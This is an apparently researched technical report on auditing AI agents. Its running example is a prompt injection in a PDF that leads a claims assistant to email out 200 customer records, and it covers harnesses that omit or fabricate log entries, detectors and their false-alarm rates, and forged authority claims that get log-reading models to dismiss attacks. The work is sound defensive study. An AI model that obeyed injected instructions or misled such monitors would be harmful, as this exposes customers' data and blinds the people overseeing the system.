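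The study began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, aider and SWE-agent. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by their own software, and one of these added a checksum. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant lines of code. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. Human reviewers checked a sample of the study's other judgements but none of these sixteen. The selection is mostly coding agents and excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

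Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to aider, a coding assistant, and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28. The formula hashes whatever the harness writes, so a record that was false from the start still verifies if it isn't changed afterwards.

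An unmodified harness can also produce incomplete logs. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model to send one, but its saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. It also leaves out some calls that it rejects because of their arguments. In one set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the records of 19 out of 28 SWE-agent runs lacked tool calls that the model had made.

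SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls, so the missing records didn't hide any completed action, but they could still matter in an investigation. If the claims assistant asked to email 200 customer records and the harness rejected the request on a technicality, the attempt would be the company's first sign of the poisoned PDF. Dai and colleagues found 33 records that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses in the study. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

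### What careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether people and language models could detect false records. They took 115 records and altered a copy of each by removing, rewriting or adding one piece of text. They gave the originals and the altered copies to three language models in separate sessions. Twenty people also read them, with three people judging each copy.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
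|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five of the clean records. False alarms become a bigger problem when alterations are rare. If 100 records in 10,000 are altered, Claude's rates would produce 49 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so about nine flags in ten would be wrong. Gemini's rates would produce 85 correct flags and 4,158 wrong ones.

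The researchers revised their alteration method until a strong model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could identify the altered one no better than by chance. Readers would presumably detect cruder alterations more often.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models whether aider's records were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. They did better with invented sentences, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

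When given the record, the models correctly named the fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of the main runs, compared with at most 17% when given only the finished code. They also overrated their evidence. The share of passages they labelled as based on more than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A fluent and mostly correct incident summary from a model is therefore weak evidence that the log behind it is complete.

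### Comparing the harness with a second writer

Investigators can check the harness's log against a record that the harness didn't write. Dai and colleagues set up two recorders for this purpose. One sat between the harness and the model and stored every request and reply, while the other logged program starts and file changes on the machine. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness that used a hash chain and a public timestamp.

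A program then compares the two accounts in both directions. If R is the set of entries in the harness's record and L is the set in the ledger, then

- L \ R, the entries in the ledger but not the record, are what the harness left out.
- R \ L, the entries in the record but not the ledger, are what the harness invented or changed.

Suppose the harness hides the theft from the insurance company by writing a three-row result and one email in its record (R). The ledger (L) holds a 200-row result and two emails. L \ R contains the 200-row result and the email to the outside address, and R \ L contains the three-row result. The program needs a rule for splitting each log format into entries and a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

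| Records tested | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider runs with false records | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Main runs, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Cannot be measured |
| Runs with a second model, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions chosen beforehand |
| Runs with a third model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

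The last row is the strongest evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule before the records existed. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, but it had found calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. The program also flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with the ledger from the wrong run, so the rules weren't too lax to raise an alarm.

The result of 109 out of 115 deserves more caution because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. Without those exemptions, the program would have flagged nearly a third of the clean records. Most of these false alarms happened because the harness never sends a run's final tool result back to the model, so the ledger had no copy of its text. A company that connects a new harness should expect a period of false alarms while it learns which differences are normal.

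Zero false alarms in 84 records is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. At 100,000 requests a day, a 3.5% rate would mean 3,500 false alarms daily. The study is too small to show whether the real number would be closer to 3,500 or to none.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to write 100 false entries that the program would miss. The program caught all 65 newly worded entries but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry match only one record entry, caught the repeats but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

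Each of the ledger's two parts can reveal tampering that the other misses. In another test, a modified harness changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger therefore recorded the false result as part of the harness's message to the model. But the part that monitored the machine had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs in which the test had failed.

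For the insurance company, the database and the mail server would do much of that work, because the claims assistant's important actions happen on other machines. The study doesn't show how well this would work, since it covered five coding harnesses and fourteen software tasks of at most seven minutes each, under one operator, and none of the tasks involved stolen data. At the end of a run, the ledger also records the last program's exit code but not its output. An agent's last action could easily be a data theft, so it is also worth recording how much data leaves and where it goes.

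### If both writers are compromised

An intruder who controls the harness and the ledger can make them tell the same false story, and the comparison will find nothing. The chance of this is

P(both) = P(harness) × P(ledger, given harness)

Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over the harness in a given year. If the ledger has separate administrators and the intruder then has a 5% chance of reaching it too, the chance of the intruder reaching both that year is 1 in 1,000. If one administrator's password opens both, the 5% rises to nearly 100%, and the chance of the intruder reaching both is about 1 in 50.

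Dai and colleagues enforced the separation in their runs with the third model. The harness and the ledger used different database accounts, and the harness could reach the outside world only through the program that logged its traffic. All its attempts to connect another way failed.

The remaining danger is the operator, who runs both. The model provider may then hold the only unaltered copy of the model's traffic. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs. Each copy matched the ledger exactly, and the comparison gave the same findings whether they used the provider's copies or the ledger. They checked only one provider, and a customer can use this method only if its provider keeps such copies and releases them.

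Even an honest provider's copy would not show whether the mail server sent the email to the outside address. If an intruder also controlled the mail server's log, the company would need outside evidence, such as traffic records from its internet supplier or logs from the recipient's mail provider. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that without an outside copy, the ledger only shows that the operator's records agree with one another.

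### Routine checks

Comparing every word requires content logging on both sides. Four cheaper checks work with metadata and can run every day.

The harness should number its records consecutively. If the log jumps from 5,017 to 5,019, a record is missing. Each copy of the harness needs its own series, or two copies will produce duplicates and false gaps. The company should also store the latest number separately from the log, so it can tell if the end of the log disappears. Numbering only reveals the loss or deletion of records that the harness created. SWE-agent never created a record of the replies it rejected, so its log would have had no gap in the numbering.

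Comparing totals between systems can catch that kind of omission. The number of model calls in the harness's log should match the provider's, and the number of emails should match the mail server's. If the harness logged 21,406 emails on Tuesday and the mail server logged 21,407, the company can look for the message ID that appears in only one log. If retries routinely cause a difference of 50, one hidden email won't stand out, so the company should compare IDs wherever both systems have them. Comparing IDs also catches a missing record and an invented one that would cancel out in the totals.

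The company should also send test events on a schedule. Every hour, a program could ask the assistant to look up an invented customer, read a marked file and email a test address. The program would then check that each system recorded its part with the right names and numbers. Korman found the Copilot gap in a similar way, while trying to produce ordinary log entries.

The tests have to continue after a fix. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log certain administrative actions, including changes to an agent's sharing, authentication and logging settings, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it by 5 October, but two of the four affected events later stopped being logged consistently and were still unreliable when Datadog published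 its findings in March 2026. A company that tested only once, in October, could have relied on those entries for months.

A fault may affect only some requests. If it affects a share f of them at random, n tests have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of catching it. For a fault that affects 5% of requests, 59 tests give a 95% chance, which takes about two and a half days at one test an hour. A 1% fault takes 299 tests, or twelve and a half days. The formula doesn't apply to a fault in a tool that the tests never use, or one that depends on wording they never try, so the program should rotate through every tool and phrase its requests in many ways. An exercise that reconstructs a whole theft shows whether the records, which these small tests check individually, are sufficient together.

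Finally, the company needs an alert for when records stop arriving, because a disk is full, a password has expired or somebody has switched logging off. During working hours, the claims assistant handles about 167 requests a minute, so even one minute without records would be suspicious. At night it might handle six an hour. If those requests arrive at random, the chance of no records in a given 20 minutes is e⁻², or about 14%, so a 20-minute alert would raise several false alarms a night. Waiting an hour reduces the chance to about 0.25% but lets an intruder work unlogged for an hour before the alert goes off.

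A *heartbeat* avoids this trade-off. Each system writes a short record every minute, even when it has no activity to log, and an alert goes off after five minutes without one. The alert has to run outside the harness, because a harness that has crashed can't send it. It should also track each source separately. If the mail server produces 2% of the company's records, the total would barely change when they stopped, but the lost records would include the only independent record of the email to the outside address.

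## Turning records into alerts

If nobody examines the records of a theft, the probability of examination in the detection formula is zero, and so is the chance of detection, even when the records are complete, linked and unaltered. At 100,000 requests a day and two minutes per trace, reading every trace would take over 400 analysts. A program therefore has to select the few traces that a person reads, and there are four common ways to do this.

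| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Attacks that somebody has anticipated | New attacks, and known ones that stay below the rule's limits | Writing, testing and updating the rules |
| Baselines of normal behaviour | Unusual activity, including some that nobody anticipated | Theft that resembles ordinary work | False alarms whenever the work changes |
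| Planted decoy records | Bulk copying, and browsing without a work reason | Thefts that never touch a decoy | Keeping the decoys realistic and out of real work |
| Review by a language model | Actions that don't fit the user's request | Attacks that the model misjudges | A charge for each trace, false alarms, and exposure to an attacker's text |

### Two rules for the claims assistant

The insurance company could start with these two rules:

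1. Send an alert when one trace contains, in this order, a passage from an outsider's document, a lookup that returns more than 20 customers, and a message to an outside address that the company has not written to in the past 90 days.
2. Send an alert when the assistant saves a memory note while an outsider's passage is in its context, and a later request that loads the note sends a message to a new outside address.

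Rule 1 would raise an alert at 14:10:15 on Tuesday, when the second email goes out. It requires all three conditions because each is common in legitimate work. Claimants' letters turn up in many searches, mailings need bulk lookups, and a newly hired loss adjuster has a new address. Rule 2 covers the false "audit" note, where the PDF and the stolen summaries are in different traces.

Rule 1 would miss a thief who takes 15 records at a time or sends them to an address the company already writes to. It would also miss an attack like EchoLeak, which sent data out in an image URL, unless the company counts web requests as messages.

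A rule that searches for the wrong field name, such as OpenTelemetry's old one, will miss records without producing an error. Language models often make this kind of mistake when they draft rules. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) lists wrong log sources, unsupported fields and overly broad conditions among the common faults. Several models in the study wrote rules that were correctly formatted in Sigma, a shared format for detection rules, but had weak detection logic. The company should therefore replay Tuesday's records through each new rule and check that the alert arrives.

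Rules can also search the text itself. *Best practices for monitoring LLM prompt injection attacks to protect sensitive data* (Sobolik, 2024) suggests scanning prompts for phrases from known attacks, strange links and encoded messages, and answers for personal data. Sobolik wrote it for Datadog, which sells such scanners. A scan for personal data would be little use at the insurance company, because nearly every correct answer about a claim contains some.

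### Baselines and decoys

A baseline describes normal activity, such as how many customers a clerk looks up or which tools the assistant uses for each kind of question. Some detectors learn the difference between normal and attacked sessions from labelled examples. How well they learn it depends on what the log contains.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained attack detectors on recorded tool calls and measured their *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector scored 0.64 when it used only tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of each response, and 0.92 when it used the text of the arguments and responses instead.

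Metadata could still help detect theft. Most of the attacks in Zavrak's main test changed the content of the tool calls, not which tools the agent called, and his metadata left out recipients and row counts, which are the clearest signs of the poisoned PDF. The test does show that a log with little more than tool names is a poor basis for a baseline. Tests can also overstate how well a detector built on such a log works. When the training and test sessions shared tasks, the metadata score rose to 0.90, apparently because the detector had learned which tools went with which task.

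*Decoy records* can reveal a theft without the company having to define normal behaviour. The company adds invented customers to its database and raises an alert whenever anyone reads one. A thief who copies the whole database will trigger the alert, but a smaller theft may not. If one customer in 1,000 is a decoy, a thief who takes 200 records at random has about an 18% chance of hitting one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). With one in 100, the chance is 87%, but a database of two million customers would then need 20,000 decoys. A more practical approach is to place a few where a thief is likely to look, such as among famous or wealthy policyholders.

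Backups and monthly reports will also read the decoys, so the company has to exempt those programs from the alert. It should use different invented customers for its hourly logging tests, which would otherwise set off an alert every hour. A decoy can also reveal a theft that left no log records. If the invented customer has an email address that the company monitors, any message to it suggests that somebody has the customer list.

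### One malicious request in 100,000

Suppose one of the day's 100,000 requests is malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds accurate. The expected numbers are:

- True alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- False alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take 167 hours of work a day, so analysts would soon stop reading them carefully.

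Requiring a second, independent signal of the same quality cuts the expected false alarms to 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10. The expected true alarms fall only to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so about one alert in 13 is real.

In practice, two signals are rarely independent, because the same unusual but honest work tends to trigger both. When a clerk sends 200 policyholders' details to a new printing firm, the lookup is large and the address is unfamiliar. The second factor in the false-alarm calculation should therefore be the chance that the second signal fires on a harmless request that the first has already flagged. If that chance is 30% instead of 1%, 300 false alarms remain. The company should look for signals with different innocent causes. For example, comparing the number of records returned with the number the clerk asked for would not flag the mailing, because the clerk did ask for 200.

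Evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents often hide this problem because attacks make up far too much of their test data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. A simple trained detector they tested had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real, or about 12 false alarms for each real one. It flagged 19% of harmless sessions, so at the insurance company it would raise about 19,000 false alarms a day.

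The detector's false-alarm rate also varied with the type of harmless session, from 12% for ordinary sessions to 39% for deliberately difficult ones. A supplier can therefore improve its published rate by testing on easy cases, so a buyer should ask what harmless sessions the supplier used.

These detectors also adapted badly to change. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, as if every tool were new, the share of harmless sessions flagged rose from 19% to 66%. Detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, did no better than chance on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. One had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, largely by learning how the sessions there had been generated. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but in under 5% of the attacked ones. The insurance company should therefore set alarm thresholds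 on its own traffic and recheck them whenever it adds a tool.

AlignmentCheck, a monitoring prompt from Meta, did transfer to AgentDojo. With this prompt, a language model judges whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. With a Llama model, it scored 0.93 and caught 90% of successful attacks, but it also flagged 17% of harmless sessions. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 4% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo but 31% in AgentDrift.

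Using both models would not provide two independent signals. Abbasi and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and found a kappa of 0.69. If the models' errors were independent, their reported detection and false-alarm rates would imply a kappa of only about 0.45 to 0.5. The models evidently make some of the same mistakes, which is unsurprising since they followed the same prompt.

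### Adding up a slow theft

A thief who exports records slowly can stay below every daily limit. Suppose a clerk normally reads 40 customer records a day, and a thief with the clerk's login reads another 15. A limit of 80 would usually stay silent at 55. A *cumulative sum* detects the theft by adding up the small daily excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the number of records read on day t, m is the normal daily mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so quiet weeks don't offset a later theft. The company raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level.

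With m = 40 and k = 5, each day of the theft adds 55 − 40 − 5 = 10 to the sum. If the alarm level is 100, the sum reaches it on the tenth day, after the thief has taken 150 records. On a normal day the calculation subtracts 5, so the sum tends to stay near zero.

This expected path assumes that the normal mean is known and stable, that the theft runs at a constant rate, that the sum is zero when the theft begins, and that the counts don't vary. Real counts vary, so the next table assumes they are independent from day to day and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. It uses a standard approximation for the waiting times.

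| Alarm level | Average wait for a real theft | Records stolen by then | False alarms among 200 clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.7 working days | 70 | One every 1.7 working days |
| 50 | 5.7 working days | 85 | One every 4.7 working days |
| 100 | 10.7 working days | 160 | One every 700 working days |

A lower alarm level detects the theft sooner but gives analysts more false alarms. Under these assumptions, a level of 50 might be the better choice, since it nearly halves the loss for about one false alarm a week. The daily limit of 80 would have only a 6% chance of detecting the theft in its first ten days.

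The assumption of a stable mean is the most likely to fail. A storm could raise every clerk's count to 55, and within two or three weeks the company would have about 200 false alarms. It can avoid this by replacing m with each day's median count for clerks doing the same job. Recalculating m from each clerk's own recent weeks would be a mistake, because the theft would gradually become part of the baseline.

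A thief who takes fewer than k extra records a day may never set off the alarm. At four a day, the thief would take 1,000 records in a working year. Counting only customers without open claims would allow a smaller k, because the normal count would be lower and probably steadier.

### Language models as log investigators

Language models could take over some of the log reading. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes AuditBench, a benchmark that tests them on system logs from Linux and Windows machines. Of its 51 scenarios, the researchers staged 25 on virtual machines and took 26 from a public dataset by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

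The models had four tasks: decide whether an alert was real, find stolen data, find an attacker's moves to other machines, and find changes that would let an attacker keep access. The table combines both sets of scenarios for three of these tasks, using a compact version of the logs.

| Model | Real attacks recognised, of 10 | Harmless log sections flagged, of 166 | Data thefts found, of 7 | False reports of data theft | Moves to other machines found, of 24 |
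|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 134 | 7 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 133 | 7 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 24 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-5's results on data theft are encouraging, but seven thefts are too few to establish a detection rate. The Gemini models recognised every attack partly because they flagged about 80% of everything. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026) reports the same tendency in small models, which marked almost every session as suspicious before further training. After training, Phi-4-mini caught 97% of attacks, while Llama-3.2-3B caught under 40%.

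The names of files, programs and tasks misled the models in AuditBench. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms shared by at least four models, and in 18 of them the models' explanations relied heavily on these names. One harmless scheduled task, for example, was called "clear_logs". Most other false alarms were less widely shared, and 350 came from only one or two models. Requiring several models to agree could therefore remove many false alarms, but it would also discard real attacks that only one model finds.

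Newer models have done much better when given specific questions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models a set of logs and 31 questions about two attacks on an invented company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, at about 31 cents per attempt. But the questions have been public since 2017, and models could answer a substantial share without seeing the logs. For 23 of the questions, the researchers also supplied context from earlier ones.

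Models have done far worse without questions to guide them. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of them on average. According to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*, Kumar heads Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, so he may have a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short. The two tests used different models and scoring, but a gap this large suggests that a model is more useful for examining a suspicious trace than for searching a whole day's log.

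Cost is another reason to investigate only a fraction of requests. Investigating all 100,000 daily requests at 31 cents each would cost $31,000 a day, while investigating 1% of them would cost $310. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system in which an inexpensive filter selects the actions that a language model examines. Another language model writes the filter's rules and revises them after failures during development. Any attack that the filter misses never reaches the examining model, so the rules have to be broad, even if that means more false alarms at the first stage.

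An analyst should also check a model's account of how far an attack got. In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models linked records from 216 stages of simulated attacks and asked whether the records showed preparation, execution, a result, or too little evidence to tell. The best model was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and some correct answers came with faulty reasoning. The insurance company, for example, should confirm in the mail server's log that the email was sent before it tells 200 customers that their data was stolen.

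### Instructions hidden in the log

A content log stores the attacker's instructions from the poisoned PDF, so a model that uses the log to investigate the attack may read them. Those instructions could include another prompt injection, aimed at the investigating model, such as a false claim that the security team has already approved the email.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether an outsider could get GPT-4o mini to label malicious records harmless by adding text to log fields that the outsider can write. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked, but false claims of authority worked 68% of the time. Telling the model that the fields were untrusted data cut that rate to 15%.

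Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the log's formatting corrupted 96% of them when there were no defences and 38% when the model had to choose from fixed templates. Most of the corrupted summaries left out the attack or played it down without calling the record harmless, so a program that searched for false "harmless" verdicts would have missed them. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and one small, older model, so their percentages may not hold for current models.

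One defence is to keep the outsider's text away from the monitoring model. AlignmentCheck reads the user's request and the agent's actions but not the results of tool calls, so it would never receive the PDF. It could still compare a question about three claims with an email of 200 records. But the attacker's words might reach it through the text of an email, and it could not identify the passage that caused the theft.

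Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any verdict of "harmless", and that people review important decisions. The company should go further and not let a model close any alert raised by its two rules. This saves analysts less time, but a person can read every alert if the rules are specific enough to produce only a few a day.

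## How long to keep logs, and how to protect the data in them

A content log of the poisoned PDF theft would hold both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data. When the assistant emailed 200 customer records to the outside address, the harness would have copied all 200 into its log. The company could use that copy to work out whom to warn, but another thief could also steal the records from the log, which is often less well protected than the database.

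Ordinary work fills the log much faster than thefts do. If 200 clerks each look up 40 customers a day, a 90-day content log covers about 64 working days and holds records on up to 512,000 customers, about a quarter of the company's two million. Clerks may also paste in passwords or draft contracts that nobody planned to store.

Logging too much, unlike logging too little, can itself expose data. MITRE lists this weakness as *CWE-532*, "Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File", and warns that such logs often give attackers an additional, less protected path to the data. In one of its examples, a program logs customers' names with their credit card numbers. In another, a program logs error messages that reveal the names of database tables, which could help someone attack the database itself.

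### Conversations left open to the internet

In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz examined the public systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Within minutes it found a database that anyone could open without a password. One table held over a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, with users' chats and API keys (passwords that programs use to reach a service) in plain text. An intruder would have had full control of the database and could have altered or deleted the logs as well as read them. DeepSeek promptly secured the database when Wiz reported it, and Fortune (2025) covered the exposure on 31 January.

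Similar exposures have occurred in 2026. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes an open storage account at 302.ai, a company that gives customers access to many models. The account held over 144,000 chat logs. Some came from a corporate customer's support chatbot, and the people in those logs may never have heard of 302.ai. Cybernews found the files on 2 August, told the company on 11 August and saw that the storage was closed on 8 September. It had no evidence that thieves had copied the files.

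404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a larger exposure at Chat & Ask AI, where a misconfigured database gave a researcher access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, he alerted the developer on 20 January 2026, and the developer reportedly fixed the fault within hours. He found the same flaw in 103 of 200 iOS apps he tested. The database held the app's chat histories, not a security log, but a content log would contain much the same text.

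Keeping logs only briefly limits the damage from an exposed server only if someone soon closes it to outsiders. Chat & Ask AI's database held users' complete histories, while Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an unprotected server at Vyro AI, a maker of chatbot apps, that held only two to seven days of logs. A thief could have taken at most a week's logs from Vyro AI in one visit, but could have collected every new log by returning every other day.

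Sensitive data can also enter a log by a route nobody thought to check. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many different models, let customers run their own safety checks. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), such a check could return the whole request as its result. LiteLLM then logged that result, including any keys, where people with access to spending logs or traces could read it. LiteLLM fixed the bug but lists its duration as unknown, so customers had to replace any key that might have appeared. An earlier flaw in LiteLLM leaked keys for the tracing software Langfuse. According to AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, those keys could give access to the Langfuse project storing every request.

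### What each remedy costs an investigation

Most of the remedies in this table appear in OWASP's *MCP08:2025* (2025). They differ mainly in whether investigators can get the original text back.

| Remedy | What it does | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Blanks out sensitive text before storage | The text, permanently |
| Tokens | Replace each identifier with a random stand-in and keep the list of pairs elsewhere | Names, until someone opens the list |
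| Field encryption | Makes chosen fields unreadable without a key | Quick searches, and the text itself if the company loses the key |
| Keyed fingerprints | Store a short code computed from the text and a secret key | The text, though they can still recognise an exact copy |
| Separate stores | Put metadata and content under different administrators | Time, because one search no longer covers both |
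| Two-person access | Requires a second person's approval to open content | Time, especially at night |
| Recording who reads the logs | Adds a record of each search or export | Nothing, but somebody has to check the records |

Masking personal data in the logs can also remove evidence of theft. A rule that masks every email address would hide the customers' addresses, but also intake@example.net, the best clue to the theft. The company should therefore mask the addresses in the email's text but keep the recipient field.

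Masking programs also miss some sensitive data. If 100 requests a day contain a password and the program masks 99% of them, about one password a day is logged unmasked, so a 90-day log contains about 90. A program that looks for ordinary names would probably also miss encoded ones, like those in ShadowLeak.

Masking a password barely hinders an investigation. Investigators need to know which password to replace but not what it was, so the harness can log the password's identifier instead.

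Tokens let the company count how many different customers each clerk looked up, which it needs to detect slow thefts. Each customer must keep the same token throughout, because if the company issued new tokens every month, a customer looked up in March and again in June would count as two people.

Keyed fingerprints fix a weakness of ordinary hashes. A seven-digit customer number has only ten million possible values, so a thief who steals the hashes can hash every possible number and see which ones match. A keyed fingerprint is a message authentication code, F = MAC(k, text), and a thief without the key k cannot test guesses this way. The company, which holds the key, can still check whether a particular customer number appears in the log.

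Encryption can also make deletion compatible with write-once storage. If the company encrypts each day's text with a separate key, it can delete a day's text by destroying that day's key, even though the encrypted record stays in storage. A hash chain built on the encrypted text can still be verified afterwards.

People who can read content logs can see customer records without querying the database, so insiders have another way to steal data. OWASP recommends separating the people who monitor daily operations from those who investigate security incidents, and auditing the logging system. That audit needs only metadata, so it doesn't create another store of private text. Someone outside both groups should review the audit.

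### One record before and after treatment

The table below shows the record of the email to the outside address, first entirely in plain text and then with several of these remedies applied.

| Field | Before | In the main log after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 14:10:15 | Unchanged |
| Trace | 7f3a | Unchanged |
| User | clerk-0381 | Token U-618 |
| Customers | 200 customer numbers | 200 tokens |
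| Recipient | intake@example.net | Unchanged |
| Size | 400 KB | Unchanged |
| Body | 200 customer records | Keyed fingerprint a6d0 |
| Passages read | Full text of five passages | Five passage identifiers |
| Mail server login | Password | Password's identifier, mail-12 |

The harness encrypts the body, the passages and the clerk's question, and puts them in a separate content store under the same trace identifier. The alert for an outsider's passage, a bulk lookup and a new address still works, because it doesn't use that text.

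| Question | Main log alone | With the token list too | With the content store too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a large email go to an unfamiliar address? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which clerk's request led to it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which customers should the company warn? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the clerk ask for 200 records? | No | No | Yes |
| What did the hidden instructions tell the assistant to do? | No | No | Yes |

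A thief who copies only the main log gets the recipient, the size of the email and 200 tokens. The tokens reduce the exposure, but the thief might still identify a few customers from the timing of their claims.

### Thefts that outlast their logs

If a theft began D days before its discovery and the company keeps logs for R days, the number of days missing from the logs is

max(0, D − R)

If a company keeps logs for 90 days and discovers a theft 120 days after it began, the logs from the first 30 days are unrecoverable. If the attacker took 200 records a day, the company cannot identify 6,000 of the 24,000 stolen records from its logs. Automatic deletion continues after discovery, so if the company needs a week to stop it, 37 days of logs are missing and the number of unidentified records rises to 7,400. Analysts should therefore be able to freeze the logs as soon as they suspect a theft.

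The missing days can also hide how the theft began. Suppose the assistant saved the false "audit" note on day 1 and the company deleted the PDF on day 2. On day 120, the logs would show the assistant sending copies of claim summaries because of the note, but they would no longer show how the note was created.

The next table shows how many days are missing from the logs under several retention periods, given the dwell times from Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

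| Logs kept for | 14 days (overall median) | 122 days (espionage median) | 393 days (BRICKSTORM average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 | 115 | 386 |
| 90 days | 0 | 32 | 303 |
| 180 days | 0 | 0 | 213 |
| 365 days | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 400 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 180-day row matches how long Microsoft keeps its paid records of other companies' AI applications. The 365-day row matches the minimum OWASP gives for PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard.

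Medians and averages conceal the longest thefts. Suppose one theft in ten is espionage with a median dwell time of 122 days, the rest have a median of 14, and within each group discovery is equally likely every day. The share of thefts that outlast the logs is then

P(D > R) = 0.9 × 2^(−R/14) + 0.1 × 2^(−R/122)

This gives about 7% for 90 days, 3.6% for 180 days and 1% for 400 days. Published dwell times may also be too short, because investigators can date an intrusion only from the earliest evidence they find, and old logs may already be gone.

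The company can keep metadata longer than text. If each request produces 2 KB of metadata and 18 KB of text, keeping metadata for 400 days and text for 90 takes 242 GB, compared with 800 GB for keeping everything for 400 days. If the company also keeps the token list for 400 days, it can identify all the customers in the 120-day theft and would lose only the text from the first 30 days.

### When the model provider keeps nothing

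Some model providers offer *zero retention*, an agreement not to store a customer's prompts and answers once the model has responded. The terms vary, so a buyer should check for exceptions, such as text flagged as abuse. Features such as memory and uploaded files may also fall outside the agreement, because they depend on stored data.

Zero retention leaves no stored text for a thief to steal later. It doesn't protect text while the provider is handling it, so someone who can read live traffic could still copy the prompts. The provider may keep billing records, but these would show only the time and amount of text, not the contents of the 200 records.

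If the provider keeps no copies of model calls, the customer has to record their text, along with the model's version, the tool calls and the provider's identifier for each request. The customer also can't check its own log against the provider's copies, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger for 708 model calls. To replace that check, the customer can put its own recorder between the harness and the model and have separate administrators run it.

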